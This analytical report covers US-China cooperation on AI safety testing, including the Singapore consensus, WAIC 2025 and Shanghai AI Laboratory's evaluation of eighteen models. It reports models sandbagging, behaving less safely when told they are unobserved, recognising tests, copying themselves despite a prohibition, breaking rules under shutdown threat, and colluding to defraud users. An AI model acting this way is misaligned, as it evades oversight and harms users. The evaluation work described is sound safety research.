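The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Scale AI sent technical staff. Two researchers from METR also attended, as did academics from Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The largest Chinese group came from Tsinghua and included Huang Minlie and Xu Wei. Zeng Yi and a colleague represented the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Lu Chaochao and Wang Jingren came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng from Concordia AI. Dai Juntao of BAAI took part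 a month after the US government put BAAI on the Entity List.

No company from mainland China appears on the list of participants, so the meeting lacked the people who knew most about how DeepSeek or Alibaba tested its models, though their American counterparts attended. The US government's testing institute is not listed either, although those of Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore took part.

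Singapore was a practical choice because ICLR had already brought many of the researchers there, and both Chinese and American citizens could enter without a visa for short stays. It was also on good terms with both sides. Singapore belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, of which China was not a member, but Singaporean officials also took part in Chinese events. Ruimin He, who had presented the government's testing toolkit at WAIC in 2024, took part in the April meeting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in a study of how AI researchers collaborate across borders, recommend more support for such "bridge" nations.

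A planning committee of eight prepared the first draft. Song, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark worked in the United States, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin worked at Tsinghua, and the others came from Canada and Singapore. All participants could comment in writing and in person, and the writers kept the points that had broad agreement. This method tends to remove anything that one group strongly opposes, so the text is better evidence of what participants found acceptable than of what any of them would fund. The contributors spoke only for themselves, and no company or government made any commitments.

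### What the consensus asks of risk assessment

The contributors divided technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers how severe and how likely a harm would be. Development covers building a trustworthy system by specifying how it should behave, designing it to do so and verifying that it does. Control covers monitoring a running system, intervening when it misbehaves, tracking AI systems across society and preparing society for failures. The three areas are meant to provide defence in depth, in which a later layer can catch what an earlier one missed.

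Companies and regulators already rely on risk assessments when they decide whether to release a model. The contributors thought the tests behind these decisions were "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". In their example, researchers discovered only after a model's release that it gave instructions for building bombs when a user asked in Morse code.

That failure was consistent, but it occurred only with a kind of input that nobody had tried. Other failures are rare even with ordinary inputs. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 300 conversations has a 0.9999^300, or about 97%, chance of missing it, yet a million conversations would trigger it about 100 times. The contributors therefore wanted methods that use few resources to infer that a model has rare or suppressed abilities, even if testers can't easily bring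 them out.

They also asked for better metrology, the science of measurement. Current tests lack common standards, and their results are imprecise and hard to repeat. A high score may reflect a model's skill at taking tests, or may not carry over to real use. Abstract ideas such as deception are especially hard to score. Better measurement would let developers use smaller safety margins. For example, if a company must keep a hacking score below 50% and its measurements can be off by 20 points, it has to act at 30%, but if they can be off by only five points, it can wait until 45%. This margin partly determines how far below a red line an early-warning indicator should lie.

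The requests on benchmarks and audits are close to what evaluators in both countries had been discussing. The contributors wanted technical red lines or risk thresholds, and testing protocols that different organisations can apply in the same way. They noted that small choices in experimental design can greatly change what a test seems to show about a model's values. They also wanted evaluators to keep their test materials secure and up to date.

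The contributors recommended uplift studies for harms that depend on people as much as on the model. These studies measure marginal risk, much as Chris Meserole had described in Shanghai, and could start small and expand, as drug trials do. For harms that have not happened yet, the contributors pointed to methods from nuclear safety and aviation, such as mapping the chains of events that could lead to an accident. A developer could then combine all the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe. The contributors also discussed loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it. They wanted researchers to estimate how likely each proposed safeguard is to work, and cited an MIT group's plan to do this for oversight of stronger AI systems by weaker ones.

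The request most useful to rivals is for what the contributors call double-blindness. An outside evaluator would test a model without direct access to its parameters, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and the developer would not learn exactly which tests the evaluator ran. This would help because neither side normally shares unreleased models or secret questions. The contributors say such infrastructure is possible, but engineers still have to build it, and nobody has settled how much access each kind of test requires. An American company and a Chinese laboratory would also need to agree on who runs the computers, since whoever controls the hardware may be able to see both the model and the questions.

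The contributors were optimistic about sharing work in "areas of mutual interest", where a developer gains by giving its work away, and compared this to Boeing and Airbus exchanging safety information. Their first example was risk thresholds. They also thought that a country that discovers that criminals worldwide could misuse a new system might want to warn others. But they made an exception for methods of eliciting more dangerous abilities from a model, as did Bucknall and colleagues, whose work they cite for the idea of mutual interest.

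### The second meeting, May 2026

Singapore held a second exchange on 18 and 19 May 2026, again with more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. The exchange led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July. China's role in organising the exchange had grown. Five of the 14 steering committee members, including Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, came from Chinese institutions, and one of the three lead writers worked for Concordia AI.

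Companies from mainland China also took part this time. The table compares the main participants named in the two documents.

| | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large American AI companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Scale AI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Mainland Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
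| Chinese research institutions | BAAI, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua | CAICT, Concordia AI, Fudan, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua, Zhejiang University |

The two participants from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, connected the discussion more closely to the Chinese state. The participant list again included nobody from the American government's testing centre. It also included nobody from DeepSeek.

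The new document moves societal resilience out of the control area and into a fourth area of its own, because preventing harm had not been enough to stop a growing number of incidents. It also contains a more practical request that evaluators report which version of a system they tested, in what environment, on what task, how they elicited its abilities, what counted as success, and what assumptions connect the observed behaviour with a real risk. If Anthropic and Shanghai AI Laboratory had both reported these details, a reader could have seen at once why their Cybench scores for the same model differed.

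Models that recognise tests had become a more serious problem since the first meeting. The 2026 contributors cited Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator, which found that Claude 4.6 often said it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not reliably show whether the model was aligned. Researchers at Fudan have studied the same problem under the name "evaluation faking". Suggested remedies include removing clues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behaviour while it runs. The contributors thought better tests of dangerous capabilities might be critical within months.

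They also discussed loss of control more concretely. In 2025 they had mainly described the abilities an AI system would need to escape human control. By 2026 they could cite experiments on self-copying, including Pan's, and on resistance to shutdown. They treated these as early evidence about single abilities, not as proof that current systems could escape. They wanted clear red lines that evaluators can test. They also admitted that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better research would not help much unless companies had stronger reasons to use it.

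### How much the two sides publish together

Joint papers are a harder test of cooperation than an agreed list of priorities, because doing research together takes more trust. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025 (2.7%) had authors from institutions in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) in 2024. The drop in share could easily be chance. Will Knight, who did the count, used an OpenAI coding model to search the author lists and checked as many results as he could by hand, so some errors may remain.

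Zhang and her colleagues studied 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025 and reached a gloomier conclusion. They describe a Western-led network until 2009, China's rise up to 2016, a period from 2017 to 2021 when collaboration was highest, and then a split into rival camps. Zhang told The Wire China that the US-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint papers has declined in recent years.

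The two findings are compatible. The two years WIRED examined both come well after 2019, so the partnership may have shrunk and then levelled off. Zhang and her colleagues also used the Web of Science, which covers a great many journals, while NeurIPS is a single selective conference. Researchers at leading laboratories are more likely to know one another from graduate school or earlier jobs, and may keep working together after others have stopped.

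The share of papers with both American and Chinese authors also depends on which papers form the total. In the neighbouring field of AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 13 such papers, which made up 3% of the 389 papers with American authors but 22% of the 60 with Chinese authors. The two shares can move in opposite directions. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, which covers papers up to 2021, found that American researchers were increasingly likely to work with Chinese ones, while Chinese researchers had become slightly less likely to work with Americans since 2017. The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, uses China's international collaborations as the total. Americans took part in nearly half of these in 2016 and later in just over a quarter.

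The growth of Chinese research explains some of the decline. ETO's *AI safety*, a database from Georgetown University, lists 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety with American authors between 2019 and 2024, and 6,772 with Chinese authors. American output grew by 66% over the period and Chinese output by 365%. If joint papers had grown as fast as American output, their share of Chinese papers would still have fallen by almost two-thirds, since 1.66 divided by 4.65 is 0.36. That share can therefore fall because Chinese researchers found more partners at home, even if nobody ended a collaboration.

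Researchers have also become more cautious. Ren Mengye of New York University, who was communications chair of NeurIPS 2025, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and that people worried even about giving a talk at a Chinese university. His impression is consistent with WIRED's count, because one joint paper in 38 is easy to overlook.

These counts are based on authors' institutional affiliations, so they miss other forms of contact. A Chinese student working with an American supervisor at an American university is not counted as a collaboration, while a professor with posts in both countries may be counted without having any partner abroad. Researchers can also use each other's models without meeting. WIRED found that Meta's Llama models were important in 106 NeurIPS 2025 papers with Chinese authors, and that Alibaba's Qwen appeared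 in 63 with American authors. Studies that exclude workshop papers also miss some of the places where evaluators are most likely to start working together.

Bucknall and colleagues found that American researchers wrote safety papers with co-authors from China more often than from any other foreign country, but their figures stop in 2022 because the later data were incomplete. Well over half of the safety papers that *Whose Safety?* found for 2020 to 2025 came out in 2025, so the co-authorship figures end before most of the field's recent growth.

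## The World AI Conference of July 2025

Three months after the first Singapore exchange, WAIC opened in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 and ran for three days. More than 800 companies exhibited over 3,000 products, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). Premier Li Qiang gave the opening speech for the second year in a row. He said people should always control AI, and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation with a provisional base in Shanghai. China launched the organisation at the 2026 conference, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*.

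This was the first WAIC to devote one of its main sessions explicitly to safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The three main forums in 2024 had covered global governance, industry and science. CnAISDA organised the new session, a three-hour plenary on "Development and Safety", which was its first major public event since its launch in Paris in February 2025. At the session, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission officially confirmed CnAISDA's government backing.

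### Warnings from the stage

Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, told the plenary that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Scientists had given such warnings before, but this one came from an organization that tests models, advises the government and helps write Chinese standards. CAICT's 2024 benchmark had dealt mostly with content, data security and ethics, so Yu's speech suggests that it had begun to take weapons risks more seriously. However, the plenary's most specific result was a revised set of company commitments rather than a new test for these dangers.

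At the conference's main forum, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, warned about AI that improves itself. He argued that once AI takes charge of its own training, it could develop beyond what people can predict or control. He also thought that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI would gain only a temporary advantage and would weaken human oversight. Zheng had not spoken publicly about such risks before. That April, he had become the second person, after Gao Wen, to brief the Politburo on AI.

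Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, discussed cooperation with Harry Shum, a former head of AI and research at Microsoft. Both thought the United States and China had to work together to keep the world stable and AI under human control. Schmidt proposed red lines, exchanges of personnel and work to keep dangerous technology from spreading. Shum preferred to start with joint basic research and regular talks on specific topics to build trust. Schmidt's red lines would require evaluators to agree on what to measure, which they could do in Shum's regular talks. Neither man could commit a government or a large AI company to either plan.

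Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory spoke at a separate plenary on science. He proposed five levels of AI, with stricter safety standards at each higher level. A system at the fourth level would surpass 99% of human experts in many fields, and Zhou wanted it to be able to reflect on its own behaviour. He also presented the laboratory's SafeWork projects. One studies how to prove mathematically that code written by AI agents is correct, and another produced the risk framework described below.

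### Which Americans came

The American visitors were mostly professors and retired executives. Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, and Craig Mundie, another former Microsoft executive, joined a panel with Zhou and Andrew Yao. David Patterson, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, took part in the safety plenary. WIRED reported that the US government had no presence at the conference and that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major American AI company to send staff.

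The absences mattered because Shanghai AI Laboratory released test results that week for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Staff from those companies could have compared the laboratory's settings with their own.

Some of the more detailed talks took place in private. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which had proposed red lines in Beijing in 2024, met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July. The participants called for developers to provide assurance that their systems are safe, for verifiable global red lines on AI behaviour, and for research on systems that are safe by design. In earlier statements they had treated most of the danger as lying in the future, but this time they wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. The signatories included Dan Hendrycks, who heads the American nonprofit Center for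 AI Safety and advises xAI; Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun; and researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua institutes and two Oxford groups also held a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. Geoffrey Hinton met Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, and a vice minister of science and technology. The trip appears to have been Hinton's first to China, so he probably addressed the 2023 BAAI forum by video.

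### The risk framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* at the conference. It guides developers of general-purpose models through identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing and evaluating each risk, reducing it, and deciding who is responsible. Concordia AI, a co-author, calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from such models. It covers seven areas:

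- cyber-attack
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception
- AI research that escapes human control
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

To set a threshold, developers first choose an outcome they consider unacceptable, which is the red line. They then work out how it could happen by asking in what setting the model will operate, where the threat comes from, and what the model must be able to do. A concrete scenario that could lead to the red line becomes the yellow line, or early-warning indicator.

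In biology, the same test score can mean a different level of danger depending on who has the model. The paper distinguishes four kinds of user, from a novice working at home to an organisation with hundreds of researchers. Experts expect a model that can find mistakes in laboratory procedures to help novices and small teams a great deal, but to help large organisations less, presumably because they already have people who can do this.

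At least one Chinese developer later took up this kind of work. In November 2026, Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which covers models that anyone can download. Three staff members of Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) co-wrote it (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

### How the laboratory tested eighteen models

The companion paper, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applies the thresholds to eight Chinese models, nine American ones and one from the French company Mistral, all released by 10 July 2025. For most areas, Shanghai AI Lab turned the results into a safety score between 0 and 1 and set a yellow line on that scale. The table shows some of these lines converted back into the rates they represent.

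| Test | Yellow line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking exercises | 40% solved | Highest: DeepSeek-R1, 25% |
| Autonomous cyber-attack | 50% of weighted points | Highest: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 41.7% |
| Finding errors in biology procedures | 58.7% average accuracy (human experts) | Highest: o4-mini, 55.0% |
| Hazardous biology: knowledge and refusals | Safety score of 0.55 | 16 of 18 models fell short |
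| Hazardous chemistry: knowledge and refusals | Safety score of 0.513 | 17 of 18 fell short |
| Persuading people | 60% of conversations | Highest: Claude 4 Sonnet, 63.1% |
| Honesty under pressure | 40% honest | Lowest: DeepSeek-V3, 45.2% |
| Safety when unmonitored | 20-point rise in successful attacks | Largest: DeepSeek-R1, 22 points |
| Self-replication | Safety score of 0.4 | Several Qwen models fell short |
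| Collusion in fraud | None set | DeepSeek-R1 agents defrauded 41% of simulated users |

The counts for hazardous biology and chemistry come from applying the laboratory's formulas to its published scores.

#### Hacking

The paper's concluding discussion reports Cybench scores of 25% for DeepSeek-V3 and 7.5% for DeepSeek-R1, but the results table lists 10% for V3 and 25% for R1. The discussion's figures are probably a mistake, because they are used to argue that reasoning models such as R1 do better.

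Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 17.5 points below the yellow line on the laboratory's single-attempt score, but only about four points below it on Anthropic's ten-attempt score.

The laboratory built a second test, PACEBench, because hacking exercises leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. It has nine scenarios with known software flaws, three with several machines, one in which each break-in gives access to the next target, and two with firewalls. Models had up to five attempts at each. Some models that could exploit a flaw on a single machine failed when harmless machines were also present, because they could not tell which one to attack. A few got past a badly configured firewall, but none got past a properly configured one or finished the chain of break-ins. The laboratory therefore placed all the models in the green zone for hacking, though it said it could not rule out that some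 had crossed the yellow line.

#### Biology and chemistry

Concordia AI ran these tests. In one, models looked for errors planted in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1% of them and Claude 4 Sonnet 44.6%, while human experts had found 38.4%. In another, on fixing failed experiments, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9% and the experts 79.0%. No model beat the experts' average across both tests. However, the laboratory made little effort to draw out the models' best performance, and warned that more effort might show some to be past the line already.

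Every model also scored above the expert baseline on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. That baseline came from only two experts, who worked without reference material, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The laboratory cites earlier studies in which models with similar scores gave people no significant advantage over an internet search. It did not run an uplift study, which would be better evidence.

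The models differed much more in how often they refused. Qwen-2.5-72B refused 1.3% of openly dangerous chemistry questions, while Llama 3.1 8B refused 92.7%. The yellow lines for hazardous knowledge apply to an average of how much a model knows and how often it refuses, so a knowledgeable model can still clear them by refusing. Claude 4 Sonnet cleared the biology line this way, although it answered 83% of the hazardous-knowledge questions correctly. Refusals offer less protection in a model that anyone can download, since users can retrain it to stop refusing.

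Nearly all the models were in the yellow zone for hazardous knowledge under the laboratory's formulas. In its headline finding, the laboratory said more cautiously that it could not rule out that most of them were. This caution is reasonable, because the laboratory considered the zone boundaries preliminary and wanted a closer study of how an attacker would use a model.

#### Persuasion

The laboratory recruited 8,913 people to discuss subjects such as nuclear power and self-driving cars with a model. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement on a scale of 1 to 10 before and after the conversation, while the model tried to move them away from their first opinion. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 63.1% of conversations and was the only one of nine models to cross the yellow line. Five of the nine succeeded less than half the time.

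The laboratory nevertheless placed most models in the yellow zone, largely because of a second experiment in which the models tried to persuade another AI model. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate was 93.7%. This is weak evidence about the danger to people, because the laboratory found that models are easier to persuade than people.

Even the human results may be too high. A shift of one point in the intended direction counted as success, and the laboratory describes no control group that had an ordinary conversation. Someone who starts at 1, the lowest score, can only stay there or move up, so a change of mood or a careless second answer could count as persuasion.

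#### Deception

In one test, models gave their view of a fact and were then pressed to contradict it. Claude 4 Sonnet kept to its original view in 93.5% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 45.2%. Greater knowledge did not make models more honest. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the 8B version, but both were honest about 56% of the time.

Another test concerned sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The laboratory told models to aim for a particular low score and measured how close they came. This shows whether a model can control its score when asked, but not whether it would hide its abilities without being asked. The scoring formula also seems to be wrong. As printed, it gives a perfect safety score to a model that hits the requested low score exactly, and about 0.85 to one that ignores the request. No model could fall below 0.85, so none could cross the yellow line of 0.4. The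 formula may be a misprint, but until someone corrects it, readers can learn little from the sandbagging results.

#### Research beyond human control

In the section on uncontrolled AI research, the laboratory tested whether models behave more safely when they think someone is watching, not whether they can do AI research. The laboratory told each model either that it was being observed or that it was not, and then tried to get past its safeguards. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 13% of the time when it was told it was being observed and 35% when it was told it was not.

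That gap puts DeepSeek-R1 over the yellow line, but the laboratory reported in its summary that no model crossed it. The laboratory gave more weight to a second experiment, which it considered closer to real AI development. In that experiment, models judged the safety of their own answers and showed no similar pattern. A model that behaves worse when the context suggests that nobody is watching is still a problem for every other test in the paper, because evaluators are watching during those tests. The self-improvement that Zheng Nanning warned about remained untested.

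#### Self-replication

Pan Xudong's team at Fudan had told models to copy themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory instead put each model in charge of an overloaded online service, gave it a manual for the computers and told it to bring the service back to normal. Adding copies was one way to do this, and many models did so in all ten of their trials. Engineers routinely add copies to an overloaded service, so adding them is not in itself a sign that a model is trying to escape.

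The laboratory worried more about models that made too many copies. Qwen-2.5-72B made more copies than the task required in every trial, and 66 in total. Anthropic's two models never made too many.

The laboratory then told four of the models not to use the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini's rate fell from 90% to 20%. Qwen-3-32B, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, still copied itself in 90% of trials, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so in every trial. The laboratory called Claude 4 Sonnet's risk minimal because it made only as many copies as it needed. But for an evaluator who cares whether models obey a prohibition, Claude 4 Sonnet's failure to do so is one of the most worrying results in the paper.

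o4-mini's rate rose from 20% to 30% when the laboratory also threatened it with shutdown. The laboratory took this as a sign that pressure to survive makes a model more likely to break rules. Each condition had ten trials, so the difference is a single trial and could easily be due to chance.

#### Collusion

For the last test, the laboratory simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all of them AI agents. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 cheated 41% of the users when they could coordinate and 17% when they could not. Some posed as relatives or officials to make another fraudster's story more convincing. The test shows that cooperation can make agents more dangerous than testing each one separately would suggest. But the victims were all copies of Qwen-2.5-32B, and real people may be harder to fool. The laboratory set no yellow line because it thought much of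 this risk depends on society rather than the model.

### What the thresholds can show

The laboratory reported that no model had crossed a red line, but this was its own judgement, because it had no test that could have shown a crossing. It explained that red lines in hacking, persuasion, deception, AI research and self-replication would need more realistic tests, longer studies or expert judgement. The yellow lines are measurable, though the laboratory called them preliminary too.

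Its warning that newer models had lower safety scores in hacking, persuasion and collusion also needs careful reading. On Cybench, the safety score is the share of tasks a model fails to solve, so a model that gets better at hacking gets a lower safety score by definition, even if its safeguards improve just as much. The trend shows that dangerous abilities were growing, but not whether protections were keeping up, as Zhou's 45-degree law requires.

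The laboratory used the British institute's Inspect software to run Cybench, the biology and chemistry tests and some of the tests of general ability. Inspect can run each task in an isolated environment and record what the model did, which makes it easier for another laboratory to repeat a test, but users still choose the number of attempts, the length of a run and the instructions. PACEBench used an agent that the laboratory built, so foreign evaluators would need that agent as well as Inspect to check the results. Even so, the laboratory published enough of its settings for outsiders to find the problems described above, and few Chinese developers had published anything comparable.

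### The Action Plan and mutual recognition

On the opening day, the conference also released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, with 13 proposals for international cooperation. One was to build systems for testing AI risks, with shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. Others included a framework for sharing information about threats, ways to trace misuse, safety guidelines for open-source developers and more research on interpretability. The plan supported a scientific panel and a governance dialogue at the United Nations, and faster work by international standards bodies.

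Mutual recognition could spare a company from repeating the same test for each government. It would also require a regulator to rely on evaluators it does not supervise. Countries would have to agree on the test, the number of attempts and the threshold, and find a way to check that the company submitted the same model it later released. The plan left these details open. Standards bodies could settle some of them without a treaty, but they usually need years. AI models went from struggling with Cybench to solving it in less time.

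Concordia AI said the plan strongly supported joint safety measures but doubted how much would come of it. The plan was issued by the conference rather than directly by the central government, and nobody had publicly named an agency or a procedure for carrying it out. The Shanghai Municipal Government's English summary left out safety testing and emphasised technology sharing, common regulation and wider use of AI. AI Frontiers similarly concluded that China put development and growth before frontier safety in its domestic and foreign policy, and described the plan as a competitor to the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan. Without a responsible agency, a foreign institute that wanted to try mutual recognition did not know whom to approach. CnAISDA was the obvious candidate, but it could not require companies to submit models.

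### The company commitments

The commitments released at the CnAISDA plenary revised the ones that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. Five stayed the same: companies would set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure and be open about their models. The sixth, on frontier safety research, now also covered preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk situations, but it no longer mentioned agents or robots and did not define the new risks. A new seventh commitment was to take part in international safety dialogues and share good practice.

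Accounts differ on who signed. Concordia AI relied on a website run by CAICT and the industry alliance behind the commitments. The website listed five companies in addition to the original 17: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecommunications firm ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. That makes 22 signatories, including DeepSeek. But AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek and some other important companies were absent from the second round.

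Both accounts can be right if the website kept every company that had signed in 2024 and only some of them endorsed the new text. Neither account lists the companies that endorsed it, so the 22 names are best read as every company that had signed either version. DeepSeek signed the first version, but it is unclear whether it accepted the second. This matters little for evaluation, because both versions included the promise to test models. The five new signatures did not add much either, because none came from a leading developer of frontier models.

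Whether companies kept their promises matters more. The website described 43 common practices, which CAICT had been collecting since March, for carrying out the first six commitments. Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail about what any one company did. If a company says only that it tests its models before release, outsiders cannot tell which dangers it tested for, how many attempts the model had, or what result would have stopped the release.

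In the companies' defence, CAICT had been gathering examples for only a few months, and AI Frontiers describes compliance with the 2024 Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide. But it adds that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs. SemiAnalysis later found few published safety results from leading Chinese developers, which supports the critics. Signing also did not reliably predict what a company would do. Whether or not DeepSeek signed in the second round, it later paid for one of the most detailed safety assessments of a Chinese model.

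### One more safety forum than in 2024

The new plenary made safety more prominent at WAIC, but the number of forums on the subject barely changed. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, one more than in 2024, when the number had grown by half. They made up less than 16% of the more than 100 forums in 2025, compared with 14% the year before. Concordia AI called the level roughly consistent with the previous year.

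The count gives a small panel on ethics the same weight as a plenary with senior officials, so it doesn't reflect the increase in political attention. It also leaves out the 18-model test, which probably mattered more to evaluators than another forum would have. But only the figures from a year earlier could support a claim that safety was growing rapidly across the conference as a whole.

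## The NeurIPS sanctions dispute of March 2026

### The listing of BAAI

The US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, a month after BAAI helped found CnAISDA. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation goods, software or technical information covered by American export rules must first get a licence. The rules do not cover openly published research or forbid Americans to meet a listed organisation's staff.

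An American evaluator can therefore speak at BAAI's conference about a published test and discuss the results with BAAI's researchers. But giving BAAI unpublished material, such as a private test suite, or lending it computers for a joint exercise might require a licence. An American institution that co-hosted an event with BAAI would probably have to consider whether it needed a licence more often than a visiting speaker would, because partners exchange drafts, software and equipment.

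The Wire China expected the listing to make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI risks. Dai Juntao of BAAI still joined American researchers at the Singapore meeting a month later. But some Americans avoid Chinese institutions more than the law requires. A computer scientist at a leading US public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". The listing can therefore deter people who could legally visit BAAI.

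### Peer review under export controls and sanctions

In 2019, after the Commerce Department put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List, IEEE, an American engineering society and publisher, stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. The China Computer Federation (CCF), a society of Chinese computer scientists, protested. The department then clarified that its export rules do not cover peer review, and IEEE lifted the restriction. According to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, the United States limits business with the organisations on its trade lists but has no rules about their academic publishing or conference attendance.

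The Treasury's SDN list is much stricter. The Treasury freezes the assets of the people and organisations on it, and Americans may not do business with them or provide them with services. The Treasury keeps a separate list of companies it links to China's military-industrial complex. Americans may not trade those companies' shares or other public securities, but this restriction doesn't cover academic work.

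It is less clear whether reviewing a paper by someone on the SDN list counts as a forbidden service. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that in 2004 the Treasury's sanctions office reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. The reversal let IEEE keep reviewing and copyediting work from countries such as Iran and Cuba. But that decision dealt with embargoes on whole countries, while the SDN list names particular people and organisations.

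*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) considers the question unsettled because no court has directly ruled on it. Sanctions law exempts finished publications, but reviewers and editors help authors improve a paper before it is finished. In a 2024 settlement, the sanctions office accepted that an organiser could let sanctioned people speak at a public conference, as long as no money changed hands and the organiser gave no technical help. Review involves more than letting someone speak, so the settlement does not clearly cover it. A conference run from the United States therefore has some legal reason to turn away authors on the SDN list, but none to turn away those who are only on the other two lists.

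### From the handbook to the apology

The NeurIPS Foundation, a nonprofit registered in California, runs the conference. On 23 March 2026 it released a handbook for authors and reviewers with a new clause on sanctions. The clause described peer review, editing and publishing as services that US law barred the foundation from providing to representatives of sanctioned institutions. NeurIPS was therefore "unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions". The handbook linked to a government search tool covering several lists. NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

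The CCF responded on 25 March by asking Chinese researchers not to submit papers or serve as reviewers or area chairs. An area chair oversees the reviews of a group of papers and recommends which to accept. In 2025, NeurIPS relied on more than 1,600 area chairs and 20,000 reviewers, all volunteers.

WIRED found that at least six scholars publicly declined to be area chairs. One was Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who had done the job every year since 2020 and asked why NeurIPS was "the only major ML venue adopting such a policy". Another was Yuliang Xiu of Westlake University in China, who pointed out that some of the sanctioned companies had sponsored the conference. Two researchers at the Chinese company Tencent turned down senior roles, according to Caixin. On 26 March Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, who had no connection with any listed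 institution, refused to review papers. The conference could have replaced six area chairs, who are less than 0.4% of the 2025 total, but it would have struggled to replace everyone who might follow the CCF's advice.

The organisers at first defended the rule. They said it followed from the foundation's legal requirements and that they were seeking legal advice.

The dispute then spread beyond computer science to the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers. CAST accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", Tang reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). A CAST commentary called the conference "tainted by political sycophancy", according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

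CAST also stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. It stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" when researchers apply for projects that it funds. WIRED dates the announcement of these measures to 26 March, but CAST's *Statement* (2026) is dated 27 March and put them into effect that day.

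The second step was narrower than news reports suggested. The Star wrote that CAST would no longer recognise papers accepted by NeurIPS that year, but CAST's statement limited the change to applications for its own projects. CAST also said it would still acknowledge a paper's academic influence if a Chinese national society had evaluated it fairly. It did not forbid anyone to submit or attend, and researchers with travel money from a university or company could still go. Chinese universities and funders could also see from the steps how a powerful official body viewed the conference, which may have affected more people than the lost funding.

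NeurIPS reversed course on 27 March. In an apology on its website, NeurIPS (2026) said the handbook had linked to a government tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, accepted responsibility for the error, and said "there was never an intention to restrict participation beyond our mandatory compliance obligations". The organisers changed the link, rewrote the rule and described the new policy as consistent with those of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), another large American society and publisher.

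### Which Chinese organisations each version covered

Under its rewritten rule, *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS rejects papers from anyone on the SDN list and from anyone it "reasonably believes" to represent or be affiliated with someone on the list. It accepts papers from institutions the government classes as "Non-SDN".

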